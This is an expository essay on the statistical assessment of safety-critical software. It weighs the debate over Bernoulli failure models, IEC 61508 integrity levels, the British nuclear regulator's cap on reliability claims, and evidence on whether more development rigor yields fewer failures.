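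Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, agrees that these runs are not a Bernoulli process. He gives his own version, in which a one-byte counter overflows if it starts at 255. He objects that Daniels and Tudor never say what counts as a trial. For him, a trial has a defined starting state, a trigger and an outcome. If the logic solver clears its memory before each demand, the counter always starts at zero, so the previous demand has no effect and p is the same for every trial. If the memory isn't cleared, the trials depend on each other and the formula should not be used.

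A trial can also be longer than one demand. Ladkin and Littlewood define it as the period from one reset to the next and treat everything that arrives in that period as a single long input. Suppose technicians restart the vessel's computer once a year. If the program adds one to its counter every hour, the counter never gets past about 8,800 and the fault does no harm. If it adds one at each of ten readings a second, the counter wraps in under two hours, so every trial contains a failure and the first trial exposes the fault. If nobody ever restarts the computer, its whole life is a single trial, and no statistics are possible for that installation.

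Littlewood and Strigini's 1997 guide offers another solution, which is to treat the stored state as part of the input. Before each run, the tester sets the program's internal variables to values that earlier operation could have left there. The profile must include how often each value occurs. If the counter is equally likely to be at any value, one run in 65,536 fails, so p is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. At 95% confidence, 65,535 successful runs support the claim that p is under about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is true here. They don't support the claim that the program is correct, or that the next run is as safe as the average one.

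Some programs use stored state and still have independent trials. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a function that acts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to store earlier readings, since a single reading can't show a rise. They split it into a part that calculates the rise and a part that compares the rise with a threshold and starts the protective action. The second part stores no state, so the Bernoulli model applies to it.

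Other programs are harder to return to a known state. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, recounts a story about the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator, and the generator stopped working properly after somebody added code to clear that memory. So even a restart doesn't give the same starting state. Annex D nevertheless calls its statistical approach particularly appropriate for operating systems.

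The counter example is a good reason not to count the executions of a long-running program as if they were coin tosses, but it doesn't show that a program that resets between demands has no failure rate. Daniels and Tudor come close to conceding this, since they allow that the assumption may hold for a software interlock written in pure logic with no stored state. A program that closes a valve at 2.6 bar is very nearly such an interlock. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add the case of nuclear reactor protection, where engineers widely accept the Bernoulli model. A year may pass between two demands on such a system, so the result of one is unlikely to affect the next.

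### The program that meets 29 February

In another example, a program mishandles 29 February. Somebody starts it on 1 March 2016, and it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor again say that an observer at the end of 28 February would be highly confident that the program was correct.

Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because an assessment has to sample all the dates on which the system will be in use. They note that Daniels and Tudor give no instance of anyone making it. Ladkin replies that a program that fails on a particular date has the date as one of its inputs. The record contains only past dates, so the recorded profile and the future one have no input in common. In his view, such a record by itself supports no useful conclusion about the program's future behavior.

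At 95% confidence, 35,040 hours only supports a rate below about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. But more hours would not remove the problem. If a thousand copies had run over the same four years, the record would come to 35 million hours, enough for SIL 3 by Ladkin and Littlewood's table, and all thousand copies would still fail on the same day. The defense therefore has to rest on the date being an input.

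Testers can set the clock, which isn't possible with a service record. In their guide, Littlewood and Strigini suggest giving a time input a probability distribution over its range. One day in 1,461 is a leap day, so about 4,400 one-day runs on randomly chosen dates would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Ladkin mentions that engineers more commonly try to separate the part of the program that depends on the date, analyse its code, and assess only the rest statistically.

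All of this assumes somebody knows that the date is an input. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which a developer assured the assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer and the program soon stopped working. Ladkin's 2022 paper describes a similar case, in which a ship lost its radar while sailing through jammed signals in the North Sea. The manufacturer said that the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component took its timing from GPS. Daniels and Tudor are right that finding every such dependency is very difficult, and Ladkin accepts that any evaluation must deal with the problem. The leap-day example is therefore still a valid objection to trusting a record, but not to the existence of a failure rate, because over several decades the program fails with a definite frequency, on one day in 1,461.

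### Clusters, Easter eggs and a million copies

Daniels and Tudor also cite evidence that defects cluster. In one library of numerical routines, about 80% of the components had no defects. A defect in a component makes further defects there more likely, and they know of no model of failures over time that accounts for this. Ladkin doesn't see what clustering has to do with the Bernoulli model, and he seems to be right. A program's failure probability depends on how often its inputs reach a fault, wherever it lies in the code. Daniels and Tudor say much the same later in their paper, where they call defect density a static property and failure rates a result of the program's interaction with its environment. Clustering does matter for predicting how a program will behave after someone finds and repairs a fault.

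Their next example is the hidden feature, or Easter egg. A certain sequence of keys and clicks in Microsoft Excel 97 opened a flight simulator. If an operator can enter such a sequence by accident, it is an input on which the program fails, and it adds to p like any other. Ladkin makes this point, but grants that modelling becomes difficult if the trigger doesn't occur randomly. Security engineers also use "Easter egg" for a trap that an attacker has planted, which stays dormant for years until the conditions the attacker chose occur. No operating record gives the frequency of an event whose timing somebody chose in order to do damage, so the planted trap is a valid objection to step 4 of the argument.

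In their last example, Daniels and Tudor deny that running one copy for a million hours is the same experiment as running a million copies for an hour each. They argue that a million one-hour runs give no confidence that the program will last for two hours. In *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, a mailing-list post from three days after their paper came out, Ladkin (2022) calls this "purely rhetorical". He writes that nobody can predict anything without assumptions. He can't be sure that his neighbour won't shoot him tomorrow, but he can have some confidence if he knows there is no gun in the house and assumes that a courteous man will stay courteous. In his later paper he says that a million trials of one copy and one trial each of a million copies are the same in the respects that matter.

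Ladkin's answer is good for demands that begin and end, such as the vessel's shutdown, but Daniels and Tudor have the stronger argument about software that runs for months. A million separate one-hour runs are informative about such software only if its failure rate in the sixth month equals the rate in the first hour, which the runs can't show. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves require the assessor to show that the likelihood of failure stays constant over time.

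### The defenders' own conditions

Defenders of failure rates are stricter about their use than opponents sometimes suggest. Ladkin and Littlewood require an identical operational profile because a similar one is not good enough. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, in which it doesn't perform its safety function. The maintainers leave these sessions out of the operating history because they aren't normal use. A new customer's plant occasionally produces the combination by chance, and the program fails there despite its spotless record, although the two profiles differ in only a single input.

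Identical profiles are sufficient for a valid prediction, but not necessary. If no input is more than k times as frequent in the new plant as in the old one, the failure probability in the new plant is at most k times the old one, because p is defined as a sum over the bad inputs. The maintenance mode, the leap day and the planted trap all break this condition. Each involves an input that has a frequency of zero in the record but can occur in the new plant, so no value of k is large enough. An assessor most needs to know whether the new plant can produce inputs that the record doesn't contain.

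In their guide, Littlewood and Strigini are also less strict than Ladkin and Littlewood. They accept that a test profile will usually be an approximation, and advise care with the inputs most likely to affect failures. If a program behaves differently within a narrow temperature range that occurs 1% of the time, at least 1% of the test cases should fall within it. They also show how easily a profile can be wrong. If 45% of a hospital's patients are men and 10% of all patients are pregnant, a tester who draws sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of the test cases pregnant men.

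Ladkin illustrates the need for perfect failure detection with a blind observer at the urn who calls out "white" or "black" at random. Even if all the balls are white, about half the calls will be "black", so the tally gives no information about the urn. An operating record is more likely to undercount failures, because nobody noticed them or another failure masked them.

Derek Jones, commenting on the mailing list in 2015 on Ladkin and Littlewood's paper, thought that conditions of this kind made the proposal useless. He argued that anybody could recommend any distribution on the condition that the data fit it, and that engineers should instead find out which distribution their data follow and use that one. Littlewood replied to critics on the list that the paper was "no advocacy" of Bernoulli or Poisson models for all systems and was meant to tell users of Annex D what they would have to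 show. Jones's advice is sound where there are failures to analyse, but a safety system's record ideally has none, and a record without failures fits any distribution. The case for the Bernoulli model then has to come from knowledge of how the system works, for example that it resets after each demand.

### Measuring a rate

The rule in Annex D rests on the Bernoulli model and requires about 3/p failure-free trials for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. Daniels and Tudor's copy of the annex's table seems to contain a misprint. For SIL 1 in continuous use, it lists 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95% confidence but 4.6 × 10⁵ at 99%, and greater confidence can't take fewer hours. The rule gives 4.6 × 10⁶ at the lower edge of the band, which the annex uses. Littlewood and Strigini object that the table presents two-sided intervals, although a user only cares about an upper limit. However, the figures fit an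 upper limit, since a two-sided interval at 95% would take about 3.7/p.

The result gives a probability of failure and a degree of confidence in it. If a program handles 3,000 demands without failing, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, provided that the conditions hold, but one cannot say that it is correct. Ladkin faults Daniels and Tudor for not discussing confidence or how to assess it.

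Daniels and Tudor add that a single failure means starting the tests again. Statistically, an assessor could continue after one failure and still claim a failure probability below p at 95% confidence after about 4.7/p trials in total. Daniels and Tudor are right in practice, however, because nobody would knowingly leave a dangerous fault in a safety system, and a repaired program is a new program with an unknown failure probability. They contrast 10,000 hours without a failure with 10,000 hours in which testers saw ten failures and fixed the causes. Neither program has any known defects at the end, but one would expect the second to go on failing, from different defects.

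Whether anyone can collect enough evidence depends on the target. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability no worse than one in 1,000, because a hard-wired secondary system and other protections backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. For the 10⁻⁹ per hour associated with catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood concedes that probably nobody will ever be able to claim such a figure before an aircraft enters service, and Daniels and Tudor agree. The two sides therefore disagree about measurement mostly for systems with targets between these two.

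Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that other authors have credited to them. Faster computers now make it possible to run very long tests on simulated hardware, which shifts doubt to other things, such as whether the software that judges each test result is correct.

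Refusing statistics altogether also has a drawback. Ladkin has a colleague whose company makes sensors for chemical plants and other industries. Their software hasn't caused a failure in decades, but it predates IEC 61508. As Ladkin reads the standard, the company would have to rewrite the software by the prescribed methods, replacing a program that has a long, good record with one that has hardly any. His reading may be too strict, because the standard does have a route for products with a record of reliable use. But that route is little help to anyone who thinks such records can't support conclusions.

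### Daniels and Tudor's alternative

Instead of reliability models, Daniels and Tudor recommend mathematical proof where it is practicable, backed by testing. They cite the record of DO-178B and DO-178C, writing that in nearly 30 years no passenger aircraft has been lost because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. They conclude that meeting the objectives has been sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a loosely stated one. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems achieved 10⁻⁹ per hour and that following the standard was the reason. Littlewood estimates from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computer systems on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours.

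The best evidence that failure rates are unnecessary is itself a failure rate, measured over a fleet after the aircraft entered service, and it covers only faults in implementing the requirements. Daniels and Tudor themselves list accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified but the requirements were unsafe, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Such accidents are also part of a passenger's risk. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what they could claim about a system's dependability from having followed the practices for its SIL.

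## Whether software inherits the failure target of its safety function

IEC 61508 sets a failure target for a safety function but not for the software that helps perform it. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that the function's safety integrity level (SIL) does pass to the smallest part of the software that developers can show to be separate. If they can't separate the safety code from the rest, the rest gets that SIL too. Ladkin argues that the software also inherits a failure target. If he is right, developers can follow every method for SIL 3 and still deliver software that fails too often for its function.

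### The drone and the voter

Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Case Study*, makes the argument with an invented case. A drone monitors a plant that stores dangerous biological material in a built-up area. When its radio altimeters show that the ground is near, the autothrottle cuts the engine to idle for landing. Altimeters fail fairly often, and a failed one usually reads zero. The drone therefore has three, and a small program called the voter passes on the reading that at least two of them give. If one altimeter fails and the voter passes on its reading instead, the engine idles at 2,000 feet and the drone sinks towards the houses.

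The neighbours accept the drone if it is more likely than not that 20 years will pass without an accident. Assuming 10,000 hours a year, Ladkin converts this into a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The regulator asks the plant owner to list everything that could bring the drone down and to show that each cause is rarer than the limit. The voter's developer could answer that the program decides correctly in more than 96% of disagreements. Instead he answers that experienced people wrote it in SPARK using the best available methods, and the regulator refuses approval.

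Spelled out, the argument behind the refusal is:

1. The safety function has a numerical failure target.
2. The target covers the function's dangerous failures from all causes together.
3. Some error in the software is enough by itself to make the function fail dangerously.
4. Failures from one cause can't be more frequent than failures from all causes.
5. The software's dangerous failures must therefore stay below the target, minus whatever the other causes use up.

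The inherited target can be lenient. The voter's mistake does harm only when an altimeter has failed, which happens about 3 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour if each of the three fails once in 100,000 hours. The voter could then decide wrongly in one disagreement out of 12 without exceeding the limit. Ladkin's figures are stricter. His developer later finds that 98% is not enough and 99% is needed, and Ladkin leaves the reason as an exercise. Part of the reason may be that other faults can also bring the drone down, so the voter's errors can account for only part of the limit.

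### Where the argument is open to dispute

Engineers who deny that software inherits the target usually take the number to cover only random hardware failures. They are right about ISO 26262, where the hourly targets apply to hardware, but the definition of safety integrity in IEC 61508 includes software errors. Ladkin (2016) searched the text of IEC 61508 and concluded, in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, a post on the safety engineers' mailing list, that a software safety requirement in the standard is a reliability, stated to a given confidence.

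The risk calculation is a better reason than the standard's wording to count every cause of failure. The vessel's shutdown is allowed to fail on one demand in 150 because that brings fatal ruptures down to one in 1,500 years. A rupture is just as deadly whether the shutdown failed because of a software error or a burnt-out solenoid. If the target covered only hardware, a plant could meet it and still have fatal ruptures far more often than once in 1,500 years. This reason is weaker for ISO 26262, whose targets are for comparing designs and do not come from a tolerable number of deaths.

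A software error is not always enough by itself to make the safety function fail. If a pressure switch wired directly to the vessel's valve can also close it, the function still works when the program gives a wrong answer. In *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, Ladkin (2013) accepts that there are exceptions to software inheriting the function's failure target, though he also sees "a culture of denial" about the inheritance.

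Whether software inherits a failure target is a separate question from whether anybody has to show that the software meets it. Ladkin and Littlewood think somebody does, but IEC accepts compliance with the standard instead. Ladkin's earlier paper, *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), calls establishing an acceptable rate of dangerous failure a necessary step in any risk-based approach. The standard omits this step for software because engineers generally can't carry it out, and he adds that some would call the result incoherent. He also complains that IEC does not require developers to trace the software's safety requirements back to those of the system, which is how the missing rate goes unnoticed.

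In the drone story, the owner exploits this gap in court. She argues that a voter that has to be right in only 99 disagreements out of 100 needs less than SIL 1, and that the standard requires no justification below SIL 1. The regulator replies that he has a duty of care and knows nothing about how the program behaves. Ladkin leaves the verdict to the reader. The owner's claim that the voter needs less than SIL 1 looks wrong, though, because disagreements would arise only about once in three years. At that rate the table for low-demand functions applies, and it puts one failure in 100 demands at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

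### A budget for a SIL 3 function

Suppose a railway signalling function works continuously and has to meet SIL 3, which requires a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its hardware failure rates add up to 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a software failure alone defeats the function, the software's dangerous failure rate can be at most the remaining 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 17 million hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 5 × 10⁷ failure-free hours of operation. That would take one installation about 5,700 years, or 1,000 installations nearly six years, all running the same version of the program.

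Better hardware would hardly reduce the requirement, since the software would still need 3 × 10⁷ hours even if the hardware never failed. A hardware failure rate of 9 × 10⁻⁸, however, would leave only 10⁻⁸ for the software and raise the requirement tenfold, to 3 × 10⁸ hours.

The budget is much easier to meet for a function that acts on demand at a lower SIL. The vessel's shutdown is allowed to fail on 0.0067 of its demands. If the hardware accounts for 0.004, about 0.0027 is left for the software, and demonstrating that takes some 1,100 simulated demands without a failure. At ten minutes each, a test rig could run them in eight days, but they would have to match the operational profile.

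For continuous functions, Ladkin holds that the best current methods can show only that software meets the SIL 1 failure rate. To show that it meets the rates for SIL 2 to SIL 4, developers would have to prove the software perfect, which he considers feasible only for simple programs. He adds that a standard should not routinely require what nobody can do. He therefore believes that software inherits a target but that its developers usually can't show they have met it.

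In his view the fault then lies with whoever designed the function. Elsewhere in the 2016 mailing-list thread, Ladkin wrote a defense that, he says, suppliers have used in court. The supplier tells the judge that it estimated a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour from its procedures and past experience, and that an assessor accepted the estimate. It adds that nobody has run comparable software unchanged for long enough to show a lower rate, and that the stricter requirement was the client's design mistake, which the supplier had warned about. Ladkin has the supplier say that showing 10⁻⁶ per hour with 99% confidence would take 45 million failure-free hours. That is about ten times what the rule gives, but even the rule's 4.6 million hours would take one machine over 500 years.

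The defense may clear the supplier of negligence, but the client still lacks a SIL 3 function. If the function's failure target is 10⁻⁷ and the evidence for the software supports only 10⁻⁵, the client has to add protection that does not depend on the software.

### Leaving software out of the sum

Most engineers avoid the problem by leaving software out of the failure calculation. This is the practice in aviation and in much of the process industry, where equipment makers such as ABB check systematic capability separately from the failure measure.

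Some practitioners defend leaving software out of the calculation by saying that the methods prescribed for a SIL probably keep software failures down to about the hardware's rate. Even if they do, this defense works only when the hardware uses less than half the target, which the standard does not require. In the signalling example, software would add another 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the total of 8 × 10⁻⁸ would still meet SIL 3. But if the hardware's rate were 7 × 10⁻⁸, the total would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is only SIL 2, while the hardware-only calculation would still show SIL 3.

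Littlewood suggests that the aviation industry could measure its software's reliability but doesn't, because it knows the result would fall far short of what it needs. He finds this uncomfortable, and repeats a regulator's remark that it may be best not to fly on a new aircraft type until it has a few million failure-free hours behind it. The good record of aircraft already in service is reassuring about similar designs but less helpful for judging a new one.

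Daniels and Tudor report that, at a meeting one of them attended, EASA said it would not rely solely on development and quality assurance to prevent a single common error from disabling all the flight controls. When asked for the source, the presenter named a 2014 EASA document on common failures and errors in flight control functions. By their account, EASA wrote there that development assurance alone may not provide an acceptable level of safety, and that applicants should add protection against common errors, including software development errors.

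Daniels and Tudor think EASA's position has a weak basis. The 2014 document was a draft that EASA never formally issued. It relied on a 2006 position paper, since withdrawn, by a team of certification authorities' software specialists, and Daniels and Tudor do not find support for EASA's position in the research cited there. The FAA disagrees with EASA about dissimilar software (separate programs developed by separate teams for the same task), and the two are trying to align their rules. EASA says it does not mandate dissimilar software but does require independence.

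The experiments on dissimilar software give EASA limited support. Daniels and Tudor cite John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who reported in 1986 that independently written programs were very reliable individually but failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected. Les Hatton used the same data in 1997 to estimate that a majority vote among three versions is five to nine times more reliable than a single version. If a single version has a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a ninefold improvement still leaves the system about 1,000 times worse than the 10⁻⁹ allowed for a catastrophic condition. This is a good reason to doubt that several programs are enough, but it does not show that one program with a Level A file is enough.

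### The British nuclear cap

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does put a figure on software, but limits how low it can be. Its guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives a failure probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per demand as "the best (minimum) that can justifiably be claimed" for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques. ONR allows that better software engineering might one day justify a lower figure. SIL 4 requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so a single computer-based system can't support a SIL 4 function under this rule.

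A licensee has to justify claiming the 10⁻⁴. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the claim should stay at about 0.3 per demand, which gives the system almost no credit. ONR chose that value so that claims of about 0.1, where SIL 1 begins, would clearly fall under its justification requirements.

The justification has two parts. For "production excellence", the licensee shows that the developers followed current standards, worked under a quality system and tested every function. For independent confidence-building, a team separate from the suppliers carries out "complete, and preferably diverse, checking of the finally validated production software" and checks the design process and the test program. ONR highly recommends statistical testing for demonstrating a reliability figure, but wants the case for software to rest mainly on other methods. If the independent team finds a significant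 number of faults, ONR treats this as evidence against the production process too.

The table applies each treatment to a SIL 3 function that acts on demand. The function's target probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³, and its hardware fails on 4 × 10⁻⁴ of demands.

| Treatment of software | Failure probability entered | Total for the function | What the developer has to show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
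| Left out | none | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | compliance with the prescribed methods |
| ONR, full justification | 10⁻⁴ at best | 5 × 10⁻⁴ at best | production excellence and independent checks |
| ONR, no robust justification | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | nothing further |
| Inherited budget | up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | up to 10⁻³ | about 5,000 failure-free demands (95% confidence) |

The cap is a judgement, and even with it, failure probability is hard to measure. ONR asks for conservative figures at 95% to 99% confidence, and supporting 10⁻⁴ by testing alone would take 30,000 to 46,000 failure-free demands. The cap is useful because it limits how much a plant's safety can depend on one program. If several safety systems protect the most important functions and one uses a computer, ONR expects at least one of the others to work without a computer. It also tells inspectors to watch for licensees who add up credit from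 many minor computer systems, and limits the combined claim in a fault sequence to about 0.1.

In separate guidance on control systems, ONR applies the same caution to computers whose failure would start an accident. If a control system runs for two years of commissioning without a failure, the licensee may assume 0.5 failures a year. ONR says this is meant to make safety depend mainly on other equipment. The figure is less pessimistic than it looks, because two years without a failure show only that the rate is below 1.5 a year at 95% confidence. ONR also forbids licensees to divide the failure rate evenly among a system's actions. If a control system with 100 actions fails once a year, one action may account for every failure, so the protection against each action must allow for one failure a year.

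A limit on how low a failure probability can be claimed may largely determine the calculated total. Ladkin's 2011 paper describes a system with two channels, where the main channel fails with a probability of 10⁻³ and an assessor sees one chance in 1,000 that the simple backup contains any fault. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶. He then adds 10⁻⁵ for causes that defeat both channels, because he reports that the British nuclear industry accepts no lower claim for such causes. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so further work on either channel would hardly change it.

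Nick Tudor told Littlewood in 2015 that the idea of software reliability costs industry and taxpayers money and has held back the British nuclear sector. Littlewood, who had worked with the sector for 20 years, answered that he admired its technical conservatism. A research report for ONR on how to model software in a plant's risk analysis recommends more guidance on systematic software failures. It also suggests sensitivity studies, in which analysts vary the failure probability assumed for software and see how much the plant's risk changes. These studies can show which programs need a demanding target before anyone debates how to demonstrate that a program meets it.

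### Bishop's objection

In the thread *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, Peter Bishop (2016) thinks it makes little difference to long-term safety whether software starts with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ or even 10⁻³, provided three conditions hold. The wider system must have a fallback that prevents disaster, the software must contain relatively few dangerous faults, and engineers must be very likely to fix a fault once they find it.

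Suppose a program contains three dangerous faults, each failure gives engineers a 90% chance of removing the fault behind it, and a fallback prevents disaster in 99 of every 100 failures. Each fault then causes about 1.1 failures on average before it is removed. However long the program runs, its expected number of dangerous failures is at most about 3.3, and its expected number of disasters is at most about 0.033. These limits are the same whether the program fails every 1,000 hours or every 100,000, though the program that fails more often reaches its last fault sooner.

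Bishop adds that the argument still holds if the operational profile changes, whereas such a change can invalidate a prediction based on past operation. Using the software in a new plant may change how soon each fault shows up, but not how many faults there are.

The objection replaces a limit on failures per hour with a limit on failures over a lifetime, so it does not refute the inheritance argument. A plant owner who has to meet an hourly target from the first day still needs the initial rate. The initial rate also matters when repair is delayed. If 1,000 copies of a program keep running for the month it takes to install a correction, a fault with a rate of 10⁻³ per hour causes about 730 more failures, and one with a rate of 10⁻⁵ causes about seven. The initial rate would matter as little as Bishop suggests only if operators stopped the whole fleet after the first failure.

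Repair also comes too late for functions that rarely act. Without the shutdown, the vessel would rupture about once in ten years, so the shutdown faces a demand about that often. If its program fails on one demand in 500, the first failure will occur after about 5,000 years on average. Such a function is therefore likely to keep the failure probability it had when it entered service.

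## Whether more rigor brings fewer failures

Developers of a safety function that rarely acts have to make its failure probability low before it enters service, and the standards require them to do more at higher levels. Aviation regulators set a tolerable rate for each class of failure condition, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic ones. But the software objectives all concern correctness, meaning that the program meets its requirements, and a higher level mostly adds more objectives of the same kind. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby (2011), a computer scientist at SRI International, calls this a conundrum and asks how more evidence of correctness can provide assurance of a lower failure rate. He adds that the question has received little attention.

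Suppose two teams write identical programs, one under Level B and the other under Level A. The Level A team runs more tests, and all of them pass. The two programs still fail equally often in the same aircraft. The extra work lowers the failure rate only if it uncovers a fault that somebody then corrects. Otherwise it only adds to what an assessor knows about the program.

### The missing argument

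The standards don't set out the reasoning from rigor to rates, but it would have to go roughly like this:

1. The activities that a level requires find faults or prevent them.
2. Higher levels require more of these activities, so they leave fewer faults in the finished program.
3. A program with fewer faults has fewer dangerous failures in use.
4. Each step up in level reduces dangerous failures by about as much as the tables of rates assume, which is tenfold for a SIL and a hundredfold between Levels B and A.

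Developers often reason that if the requirement was for a SIL 3 system and the team followed the process for SIL 3, the result is a SIL 3 system. Redmill cites two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, who warn that this is a "false safety argument". They accept only that the team has produced the evidence appropriate to SIL 3 and that an assessor has confirmed it followed the process. Redmill adds that the choice of processes for each SIL rests on value judgements, and that even if a process did achieve the SIL in a particular case, nobody could prove it.

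### Which faults the activities find

Reviews and tests almost certainly find faults. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), Andy German of the British defence technology company QinetiQ describes years of checking avionics code and credits independent reviewers who read the code with about 60% of all the anomalies found. It is much harder to say how much any one activity contributes. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway write that there is rarely definitive evidence that any technique the standards require or recommend works.

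Part of the difficulty is that one activity can serve several purposes. The apparent purpose of MC/DC testing, which Level A requires, is to test code thoroughly, but Rushby points out that it has two other benefits. It forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code, because testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. It also helps testers find code that no requirement explains. A developer who switches to an equally thorough method could lose both benefits without noticing, because DO-178B doesn't explain what most of its objectives are for.

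The activities seem to be much weaker against faulty requirements. Rushby concludes from incident reports, supported by anecdotal evidence, that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. This reflects well on the coding, but it undermines the idea that a higher level brings a proportionate gain. The two objectives that separate Level A from Level B in DO-178C are both about checking code. If nine out of ten dangerous failures came from requirements, even perfect code would lower the rate of such failures by only a tenth.

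DO-178C's objectives require developers to show that the software requirements comply with the system requirements and can be traced to them. But these objectives take the system requirements as given, so they would not expose the vessel's mistaken pressure limit.

### The C-130J analysis

Critics of integrity levels have often cited one study that seemed to test the second premise directly. Around 1996, two companies used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on software for the Lockheed C-130J military transport aircraft. German and Mooney presented results at a symposium in Bristol in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001), and German's 2003 article gives the anomaly rates by programming language.

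| Language | Worst program (anomalies per 1,000 lines) | Average | Best, from automatically generated code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | not given |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

The programs were 3,000 to 300,000 lines long and controlled such things as engines, brakes and warnings. German judged that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. He estimated that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code. At the average rate for Ada, that code would contain 12,500 anomalies, of which 125 would matter for safety.

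German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. He concluded that static analysis finds things that even the most extensive testing doesn't. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, went further in his conference talk *Issues in Safety Assurance* (2003), presenting the result as evidence that practices for higher levels "did not affect the defect rates". He also listed some of the safety anomalies, including warnings not sent, misleading data on displays and a timing fault that made a system run backwards.

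Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams and later wrote the criticism of failure rates with Tudor, disputes the conclusion. In the mailing-list thread *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) explains that the analysts worked in parallel with the developers, before most of the code had been through DO-178B verification. They also counted everything they found, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels had personally analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had hired a single contractor to write it. The engineer who checked compliance for the certification authority rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement. Thomas, whose 2003 talk had relied on these results, wrote in the same thread that the article "certainly misled me".

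If Daniels is right, the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether Level A leaves fewer faults than Level B. The two levels differ mainly in MC/DC testing and in how many checks must be done independently, and most of the programs hadn't reached those steps, so one would expect to find no difference. Daniels accepts that some of the software may have been fully verified, but not the majority.

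He thinks the data show a benefit from the choice of language, although only one program was in SPARK. That program's developers normally achieved fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines with a similar process, while the analysis found four anomalies per 1,000. The two counts may not include the same things, but the gap is consistent with later checks removing most of the anomalies.

### Techniques that lower levels leave out

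Grading techniques by SIL, as the tables in the standards do, raises a separate problem. Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward, in *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, note that each added technique finds particular classes of defect. A team working to a low SIL can leave out a technique and lose the ability to find those defects, but the standard gives no reason why they would matter less in a low-SIL program. Static analysis, for example, can find variables that a program reads before setting them, and that mistake can keep a valve open at SIL 1 as well as at SIL 3.

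Low-SIL functions are allowed to fail more often, so their developers can arguably stop looking for faults sooner. That is reasonable if the techniques they skip are the ones that find the fewest dangerous faults for their cost. Nobody seems to have chosen the tables that way, since IEC cites experience and judgement as their basis.

Hennell and colleagues propose checking every critical program for every type of fault, and using the levels to decide how many times. They define a fault spanning set as a group of techniques that together could find all the faults in a program, and name three candidates: static analysis with formal methods, testing with high coverage, and statistical testing. SIL 2 would need one set, SIL 3 two and SIL 4 all three. One of them works for a company that sells analysis and testing tools and would benefit from the proposal, but the objection to the existing tables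 doesn't depend on that.

Hennell and colleagues also suggest how their scheme might produce a failure rate. If each of the three sets of checks achieves a failure probability of 10⁻² on its own and the sets are independent, they multiply the figures to get 10⁻⁶. This seems to confuse the probability of failure with the probability that a fault escapes the checks, and only the second can be multiplied this way. If each set misses one fault in 100, independently of the others, all three together miss one in a million. The failure probability then depends on how many faults there were to begin with and how often the inputs reach the ones that escaped. The independence is doubtful too, because faults that are hard to find by one method may also be hard to find by the others. Hennell and colleagues concede that their scheme has no clear relationship to reliability yet.

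### Fewer faults, larger programs

A program with fewer faults doesn't always fail less often. One fault in the vessel's logic solver that affects every pressure reading above 2.6 bar is worse than fifty that affect readings the plant never produces. Reviewers and testers who find many faults in rarely used code may hardly improve the failure rate.

Program size further weakens the link between rigor and failures. Bishop pointed out in *SILs and Software* that if the same methods leave the same number of faults per 1,000 lines, a larger program will have more faults. Suppose two programs are developed to SIL 3 by a process that leaves one dangerous fault per 10,000 lines. A 500-line shutdown program would have about a 5% chance of containing one, and a 50,000-line control system would contain about five.

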